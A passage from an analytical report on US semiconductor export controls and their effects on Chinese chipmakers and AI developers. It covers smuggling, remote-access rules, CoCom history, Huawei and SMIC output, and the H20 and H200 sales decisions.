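If foreign knowledge supplied 80 per cent of progress before the control, the leaky ban with a 100 per cent premium helps Chinese chip companies most, but at 90 per cent the same ban slows them down. The calculation is biased in China's favour because it ignores the loss of access to tools and assumes that companies can turn all their extra sales into research.

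The effect of smuggling also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is lower for advanced AI chips than for electronics in general. With an elasticity of 2, a complete ban would raise the average cost of chips by 124 per cent. If smuggled chips were available at double the original price, the average cost would rise by only 58 per cent, and foreign chips would keep half the market. Smuggling therefore helps Chinese buyers most when the banned product has few substitutes.

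### Computing that never enters China

A company that rents computing sends its data and programs to a distant data centre and receives the results, such as a trained AI model. Until November 2026 American rules did not restrict much of this business. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) explains that the rules covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and certain military and intelligence uses, but that critics saw a gap where a foreign company owned the chips and sold remote access to them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

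The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented capacity will supply about 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could supply 32 per cent by 2027. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) cites these figures in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* but gives no range or method for them. About two thirds of the rental demand is in Southeast Asia, so the region's data centres would supply roughly 15 per cent of China's computing power.

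If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity in 2026, they would need about 30 per cent more computing in China to replace it. At the rented share projected for 2027, they would need 47 per cent more.

Garcia Herrero also estimates how much data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The base estimate, from known owners and tenants, is 32 per cent, with an upper bound of 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Neither figure measures AI computing directly, because a data centre with a Chinese owner may serve other customers, and some Chinese tenants run shopping or social media services that need few advanced chips.

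Chinese chip designers learn less from foreign chips that AI developers rent abroad than from smuggled ones, because the rented chips never enter the country. If developers rent half their computing abroad and buy the other half from Chinese suppliers, the designers have about the same market share as with a 30 per cent smuggling premium, but they gain almost no knowledge from foreign hardware. They can still learn something indirectly, since developers who use Nvidia's chips can tell the designers which features they need.

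AI developers gain more from renting, because they can use current chips without paying a smuggler's premium and they keep everything they learn from training models. Renting can therefore help China's AI industry advance while reducing the demand that would support its chip industry.

Rented computing is also easier to cut off than smuggled chips, because a foreign data centre can end a customer's access at any time, while a smuggled chip keeps working in China after Washington changes its rules.

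### The diffusion framework and its withdrawal

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control third countries' access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. It sorted countries into tiers, with the easiest access for close allies and limits on quantity for most others. Data centres could obtain more chips by meeting security conditions. The framework also covered model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, for some of the most advanced models whose weights are kept private.

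The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. In May 2025, before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the framework and not enforce it, after protests from industry and partner governments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty that followed because the framework remained in the regulations and had incorporated some earlier guidance.

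The government never enforced the framework, so its effects on Chinese innovation remain unknown. Its limits on quantity would have applied whether or not a data centre had Chinese customers, which would have made large-scale diversion harder but also restricted buyers with no connection to China.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government restrict remote use of controlled technology. On 16 November, while the bill was still pending, the Commerce Department filed a rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presents the rule as a way to stop companies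 from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls.

The rule makes four main changes.

- Sellers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.
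- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip.
- The regulations no longer contain the diffusion framework's worldwide licence requirement or its controls on model weights.

The bureau reviews applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports.

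According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for significant computing is a total processing performance of 12 million, in one data centre or across linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Garcia Herrero considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

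The rule has mixed effects on China's chip industry. If AI developers can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad, more of them will want Chinese chips. But the new conditions for foundries make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by TSMC or Samsung. China's own factories, which are short of capacity, would have to supply more of them.

### The first weeks of the rule

Some Chinese companies asked data centres about reserving capacity before the rule arrived, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters story of 12 November, which Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays. Reservations may not have helped much, since the licence requirement also covers data centres that were already serving Chinese customers.

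Banks and funds quickly slowed or paused finance for data centres serving the large Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report of 25 November. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, says the report identified four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. It did not report any cancelled deals. For comparison, Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (made jointly by groups of banks) for data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023.

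Malaysia has a great deal at stake, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A property consultant in Johor, the country's main data-centre region, said that investors had become more selective but had not left. Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for officials to tell data centres not to serve Megaspeed or the other six listed companies.

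Mustaffa quotes an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, who predicted that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That would not mean losing half of the computing Chinese companies actually use. Some of the lost projects might never have opened anyway, because operators, according to the same manager, reserve large amounts of electricity before they have customers. The manager said they do this because the possible profit can exceed the penalty for not using the electricity.

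None of this yet shows how much computing Chinese developers have lost. Existing data centres still have time to apply for licences, and the result depends on how many the bureau grants. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices for AI chips, Malaysian server imports, cancelled leases and licence approvals. It will also matter whether American cloud companies take over the space Chinese tenants leave.

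Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts quoted by the news agency AFP expect the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. These are the two effects in the small model of innovation.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

Western governments faced similar leakage during the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members eventually included Japan and most NATO countries. They kept shared lists of restricted goods, such as computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools, until they disbanded the committee in 1994.

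The Soviet Union still obtained restricted technology through smuggling, espionage and third countries. In one case, the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced, quiet propellers that made the submarines harder to track. Investigators connected the propellers to the machines.

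The controls may still have delayed Soviet progress. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with the current controls on China, cites Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control work and estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain was judging a policy he was responsible for, and soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of chips. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

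*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union had more trouble using foreign technology than obtaining it. Its economy was bad at absorbing the technology, spreading it between industries and turning it into products. Western countries might therefore have kept much of their lead even without CoCom. China is far better at using what it obtains, so the paper predicts that the current controls will be less effective.

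Export controls can be expected to have a larger effect on a country that is better at absorbing foreign technology. Suppose that, with full access to foreign technology, a poor learner could close 2 per cent of the technology gap a year and a good learner 10 per cent. If learning falls in proportion to access, a control that halves access slows the first country's progress by one percentage point a year and the second's by five. But the good learner also gains more from any technology that gets past the control, and is more likely to invent a substitute.

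Governments may find it harder to cooperate now than during the Cold War. CoCom's members faced a clear common military threat and traded relatively little with the Soviet Union, yet they still quarrelled over enforcement, especially when Washington punished foreign companies. China is a major trading partner of most countries whose help the United States needs. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each government decide what to export.

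Washington relies instead on pressure and on rules that apply outside the United States. In the November 2026 rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. Such threats may persuade governments like Malaysia's to block ways around the controls, but they also give those governments and their companies a reason to look for suppliers outside American control. If Chinese chips become good enough to export, demand from these buyers would enlarge the market that funds Chinese research.

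## Huawei, SMIC and Chinese AI developers since October 2022

Since October 2022, Chinese chipmakers have lost access to many of the best chipmaking machines but gained customers. SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes part of the boom to American sanctions, which gave SMIC a captive market for AI chips. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China.

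These figures fit the market-size effect, but much of the demand is for simple products. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpected third-quarter growth to AI-related orders for power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers. Foundries generally make such chips on older processes.

### SMIC's three versions of 7 nanometres

SMIC was already shipping 7-nanometre chips in mid-2022, before the country-wide controls, and has since introduced two improved versions of that process. It uses the latest, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, a processor for Huawei's flagship phones. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took the chip apart and compared it with one made with TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. N+3 has about the same transistor density as N6.

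SMIC achieved this without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Its older machines cannot print lines close enough together, so it multiplies the lines they can print. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses quadruple patterning for the thin silicon fins in each transistor:

1. The machine prints guide lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Engineers coat both sides of each guide line and then remove the line itself. The coatings remain as twice as many lines, 64 nanometres apart.
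3. They repeat the process to get lines 32 nanometres apart.

Each extra step raises cost and the risk of defects. SMIC also saves space by placing electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do in N6. The lack of better machines gave SMIC a strong reason to make these innovations.

The Kirin 9030 is still well behind the leading phone chips. On one standard test, Apple's low-power processor core works 20 per cent faster than the Kirin's best core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does about 5.4 times as much work for the same energy. This is partly due to Apple's better design and partly to TSMC's better, newer manufacturing processes. The chip analysis company TechInsights found that SMIC's N+3 process remains significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*). Huawei was one of the first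 customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2020, before American rules ended the relationship, and its phone chips have not regained that manufacturing level, although SMIC's technology has improved since then.

### How many Ascend chips?

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a May 2025 estimate by analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho that the Ascend 910C's yield was about 30 per cent. At that yield, a factory makes more than three chips for each one it can sell. The estimate is weak evidence because SMIC keeps its yields secret, and the estimate predates SMIC's N+3 process. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes a TechInsights analyst who expects "significant yield challenges" with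 N+3 too.

Estimates of output are hard to compare because some count finished chips and others count dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside them. A 910C contains two dies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's shipments for 2024 and 2025 in finished chips (The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). According to a machine-written summary, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecasts about 300,000 for 2026 unless smugglers or Chinese factories supply more memory. People familiar with Huawei's plans described them in dies (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

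| Estimate or plan | Unit | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Chips | 507,000 | 805,000 | About 300,000 |
| Mizuho | Chips | – | 700,000 | – |
| Huawei's plan | Dies | – | Up to 1 million | About 1.6 million |

Huawei's plan for 2026 would provide enough silicon for 800,000 two-die chips, more than two and a half times the SemiAnalysis forecast. All the 2026 figures date from September 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

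Growth in Huawei's chip shipments up to 2025 is also poor evidence of progress in Chinese manufacturing. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. That would be enough for 1.45 million two-die chips, more than Huawei's estimated shipments for 2024 and 2025 combined.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from outside analysts, so its estimate is not an independent check on the other figures.

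Even so, Chinese companies supply a growing share of their home market. The research firm TrendForce projected that they would take about half of China's high-end AI chip sales in 2026, and analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent in the coming years (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). Because this market is protected, a company can win most of it even if its technology remains far behind.

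Nvidia's chips also keep improving. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at a type of arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, speed rises about sevenfold in four years. A Chinese designer whose chips became five times faster over the same period would still have fallen further behind Nvidia in relative terms.

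### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's output in the near term. Its estimate for 2026 includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, as well as slower substitutes. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, has expanded quickly in ordinary memory. Its capacity grew from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. High-bandwidth memory has been much harder to produce. CXMT planned to mass-produce a version called HBM3 in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*), but Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports a delay. By then, foreign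 producers were moving to HBM4. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume under its own name, although Huawei was shipping its own version without naming the manufacturer (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's researchers are due to present a possible solution in February 2027, a custom memory with a connection twice as wide as HBM4's, which they build by bonding five layers of whole wafers together. The research is aimed directly at an export-controlled product, though a conference paper is a long way from mass production.

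Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, name SMIC's advanced capacity, rather than memory, as the tightest constraint. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, had forecast that this capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026, enough to stop limiting Ascend production. Both views could be right if Huawei gets priority at SMIC, because memory would then limit Huawei while SMIC's capacity limited its smaller rivals.

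### Chinese chipmaking equipment

Chinese toolmakers have also won a larger share of their home market. Two CSIS publications give figures for different years: *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, and *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell.

| Period | Chinese share of equipment sales in China | Source |
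|---|---|---|
| Before the controls tightened | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Allen's own data |
| 2023 | 15% | Bernstein, cited by Allen |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |

The share can hardly have jumped from 9.6 to 25 per cent in a single year, so the two publications probably define the market differently. Stockpiling of foreign machines also distorts the trend. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, predicted that Chinese factories would soon buy less. If Chinese toolmakers sell $15 of every $100 of equipment and factories then cut their foreign purchases from $85 to $60, the Chinese share rises from 15 to 20 per cent without any increase in Chinese sales.

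Chinese companies supply about 40 per cent of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment, though Shivakumar and colleagues think these machines mostly go to factories for older chips. Chinese lithography equipment is much further behind. Former ASML engineers in a Shenzhen laboratory have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine with parts from older ASML equipment, but a factory needs machines that run reliably all day. In November 2026, a Chinese industry analyst quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) still described the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

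### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers can now train large AI models on Chinese hardware. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, describe several cases in the state newspaper *Global Times*:

- The state-owned operator China Telecom trained Xing 4.1 Preview on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's own software. It released the model in early December 2026.
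- In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 on about 50,000 domestic accelerators.
- ByteDance used domestic chips for the first and longest stage of training its Seed-OSS models.

These cases show that training at this scale is possible, but not that it costs the same as on Nvidia's chips. China Telecom and Huawei engineers had to adapt the model's design to the Ascend chip, which is strong overall but relatively weak at one kind of calculation. Their changes raised training speed by 15 to 30 per cent.

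Running a trained model is easier than training it, and several projects have made Chinese chips easier to use for this purpose. Huawei contributed a plug-in that connects its Ascend chips to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. On 1 December the AI company DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence maintains FlagOS, a common software layer for 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, which lets developers adapt a new model to 12 of those chips within a day. Such software makes it easier to switch from Nvidia, so it could increase demand for Chinese chips even if the hardware did not improve.

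### Getting more from each chip

Chinese developers have also redesigned their models to need less computation. One common method, mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Xing 4.1 Preview has 285 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

Training a model takes roughly six calculations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process that token. If China Telecom trained on 20 trillion tokens and got 35 per cent of the 910C's top speed of 800 trillion operations a second, training would take about 10 days on 8,192 chips. It would take about 173 days if the model used all its parameters for every token. Such a model would probably perform better, so not all of the difference is a gain in efficiency. Developers in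 many countries, including those with plenty of chips, also build models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

The start-up MiniMax designed its M4 model, released in early December 2026, with the shortage of high-bandwidth memory in mind. As a language model generates text, it stores information about all the earlier text in a cache, normally kept in this memory. M4 reads only small, relevant blocks of the cache, a technique called sparse attention, and needs a quarter as much cache per token as its predecessor. MiniMax also moved most of the cache to solid-state drives, which are cheaper but slower. The model predicts which blocks it will need next and loads them during the previous step, so the slower drives do not delay it.

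MiniMax reports that the M4 model on Huawei's 950DT chip delivers three times the output of Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Nvidia's GB300. The 950DT has half the GB300's memory and 13 per cent of its computing power. But the comparison involves different models as well as different chips, and M4 would presumably also run faster on the GB300.

Savings like these raise the level of Chinese AI but don't necessarily close the technology gap. Suppose a Chinese developer has a quarter of an American rival's computing power and finds a way to do twice as much with it. Its disadvantage shrinks from fourfold to twofold. If the rival adopts the same method, the disadvantage returns to fourfold, although both now have better models. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so American developers can adopt them.

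### Computing as the main constraint

At a MiniMax event on 6 December 2026, founder Yan Junjie gave the company's M4 model a score of 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it (Chi and Xu). MiniMax had rebuilt about 80 per cent of its technical infrastructure over the previous year, after its M3 model disappointed, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026).

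In a November interview, Yan had also said that the constraint made MiniMax's staff better engineers and researchers (汤 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*). The two remarks are compatible, since a shortage of computing power can encourage research into using less of it while limiting how many ideas a company can test. The rare-earth shortage similarly encouraged research into using less of those metals. Yan had a commercial reason to stress both points, because MiniMax markets its models as efficient and its share price had fallen from HK$1,330 to HK$156.

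Computing is scarce relative to demand, but according to the industry data that Chi and Xu cite, China's total AI computing capacity grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026.

The gap between the United States and China is smaller in AI model performance than in private investment. 汤 cites Stanford University's *2026 AI Index*, which put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Under the standard formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The index describes the gap as 2.7 per cent, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero.

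Chinese developers may owe some of this closeness to distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger foreign ones. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation and on access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027.

### Would it have happened anyway?

China set out to replace foreign chip technology long before the controls. Allen traces the goal to a science plan of 2006. In 2015 the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's main industrial plan, set targets for domestic equipment:

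- half of the machines for 90- to 32-nanometre processes by 2020;
- 30 per cent of those for 20- to 14-nanometre processes by 2025;
- a Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machine by 2030.

The state was also funding Chinese chip toolmakers before October 2022. The national chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

Allen also argues that China has made its greatest progress in fields without export controls. It dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, and its electric car industry grew with help from Tesla, which trained local suppliers. Bernstein judged in 2024 that China's chip industry would probably beat its 2015 targets for design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that progress depends more on how complex a technology is than on whether its export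 is controlled.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of controls, because Washington chose to control technologies in which China was far behind and foreign suppliers were hard to replace. Progress in those fields would be slow with or without controls. Allen acknowledges that the solar and car industries do not prove what effect controls would have had on them.

Allen's data on research spending are more useful. They show that spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. One explanation Allen offers is that the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese companies want domestic tools while leaving toolmakers free to buy American parts and advice. In this account, the 2022 controls cut off much of that help but could add little to the demand for domestic tools, which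 was already close to its maximum. But the data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may account for much of the recent growth.

Shivakumar and colleagues think the controls sped up the change by persuading customers to try domestic products. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy domestic chips and machines, and had put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry since 2014. Customers still preferred foreign products. In 2025 domestic factories supplied about 30 per cent of the chips China used, against a target of 70 per cent. Once buyers feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had a reason to test domestic machines and report their faults. The rise in the domestic share of equipment to 35 per cent fits this explanation.

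The timing alone does not prove it, because official pressure was growing too. In 2024 the government reportedly ordered telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The article has even weaker grounds for attributing the 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, since the country-wide rules came only in October and can explain little of a full-year decline.

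The two accounts overlap considerably. Allen accepts that the American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to replace American technology. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American suppliers, although no major control yet applied to it. More than 800 people worked on the campaign. The accounts differ on whether the extra demand for replacements produced better technology than China would otherwise have had.

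### A comparison that could separate the causes

The chip rules restrict equipment for logic factories at 16 or 14 nanometres and below but leave 28-nanometre factories largely free to buy it, so a researcher with purchase records could compare the two kinds of production line before and after October 2022. If the domestic share of machines rose from 10 to 30 per cent on restricted lines and from 15 to 28 per cent on unrestricted ones, the difference-in-differences estimate of the controls' effect would be 7 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison on the restricted lines would give 20.

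Comparing production lines within a single company, such as SMIC, would remove much of the influence of subsidies and state ownership. Using shares instead of sales would reduce the influence of market growth. The study should also record whether the domestic machines produced good yields, since a factory may buy a poor machine because nothing else is available.

Such a study would probably understate the effect of the controls. Companies like YMTC replaced American suppliers out of fear of future rules, so the controls would affect unrestricted lines too. If the controls also led Beijing to increase funding for the whole industry, restricted and unrestricted lines would both benefit, and the comparison would miss that effect.

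For AI developers, researchers could instead measure how much computing Chinese and foreign companies use to reach the same benchmark score, and whether the Chinese figure fell faster after 2022. To allow for distillation, they could compare Chinese companies that had rented large amounts of foreign computing with those that had not. Both groups could learn from the same foreign models, so if the companies with less computing became more efficient faster, that would suggest scarcity was the cause.

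### The self-reliance of Chinese patents

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, June 2026) measures a longer trend by tracing where the science behind Chinese patents comes from. Chen and Esposito searched 6.7 million Chinese invention patents for scientific phrases and linked 6.4 million of the patents to earlier papers containing the same phrases. They counted each phrase once, divided that count equally among all the papers containing it, and added up the shares by country.

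| Share of phrases | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In papers from China | 1% | 26% |
| In papers from the United States | 32% | 17% |
| New phrases that first appeared in China | 7% | 46% |
| New phrases that first appeared in the United States | 21% | 12% |

China's share of the papers passed the American share in 2021. By 2025 China also led in semiconductors and AI, but was still slightly behind in high-performance computing, biotechnology and quantum technology. New phrases are those that entered the scientific literature within ten years of the patent. Among older phrases, 41 per cent began in the United States and 3 per cent in China, and these shares have hardly changed.

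The first two rows of the table partly reflect how much each country publishes. Suppose a phrase appears in 100 papers, 10 of them Chinese. A patent that uses it adds 0.1 to China's total. If Chinese scientists later write 70 more papers with the phrase and scientists elsewhere write 30, the same patent would add 0.4, even if the inventor learned the idea from the same American article. The results for new phrases avoid much of this problem because only the country where a phrase first appeared gets credit.

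Chen and Esposito do not test whether the trend changed in 2018 or 2022, but their findings suggest that the controls did not start it. China became the leading source of new phrases in 2017, before the ZTE sanctions, and its share of papers overtook the US share before October 2022. The increase was no larger in the technologies the US government considers critical, where China's share rose from 2 to 24 per cent. The trend may have accelerated later, but the data are poorly suited to detecting this. The collection of papers ends in January 2024, so patents from 2025 cannot be matched with the most recent research.

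The study concludes that restricting China's access to American science is becoming less effective. That conclusion does not directly apply to chip controls, which restrict machines, components and technical help. Chinese engineers could base a lithography patent entirely on Chinese papers and still lack the mirrors and light source needed to build the machine.

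## The H20 and H200 decisions: would selling chips slow Chinese innovation?

If protected demand helps Huawei and SMIC improve, the United States could weaken that effect by letting Nvidia sell competing chips in China. Nvidia argues for this, and the Trump administration has partly agreed. But these sales also give Chinese AI developers more computing power, so the case for them depends on how much they would slow Chinese chipmakers and how soon the slowdown would matter.

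### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits. The chip calculates slowly but has fast memory and fast links to other chips. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that on 9 April 2025 the American government imposed a licence requirement on exports to China of the H20 and any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

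In July 2025, three months after the halt, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

The next decision concerned the H200, a much faster chip that Nvidia had not designed for China. President Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, and on 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that Trump called the payment a tariff.

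The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100.

The rule requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and an independent US laboratory to test the chips, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume for the American market. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the bureau still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and transfers within China.

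The chips sold to China first pass through the United States, where the government, which may not tax exports, can collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The charge is economically close to the 30 per cent export tax in the Ma–Wang–Zhu simulations, but it replaced a near-ban rather than free trade.

### Few sales, then a halt

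China was slow to accept the offer. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Reluctance in Washington does not seem to be the reason, since three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

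In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, deciding each case separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Chips that a Chinese company installs abroad add to its computing power but leave the mainland market to Huawei. A week later Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

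Sales then rose quickly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

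At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. In top speed alone, these would equal about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, or half of what SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei shipped in an average quarter of 2025. So the sales were large enough to matter to Chinese AI developers, although they lasted only a few months.

### Tightening in November and December 2026

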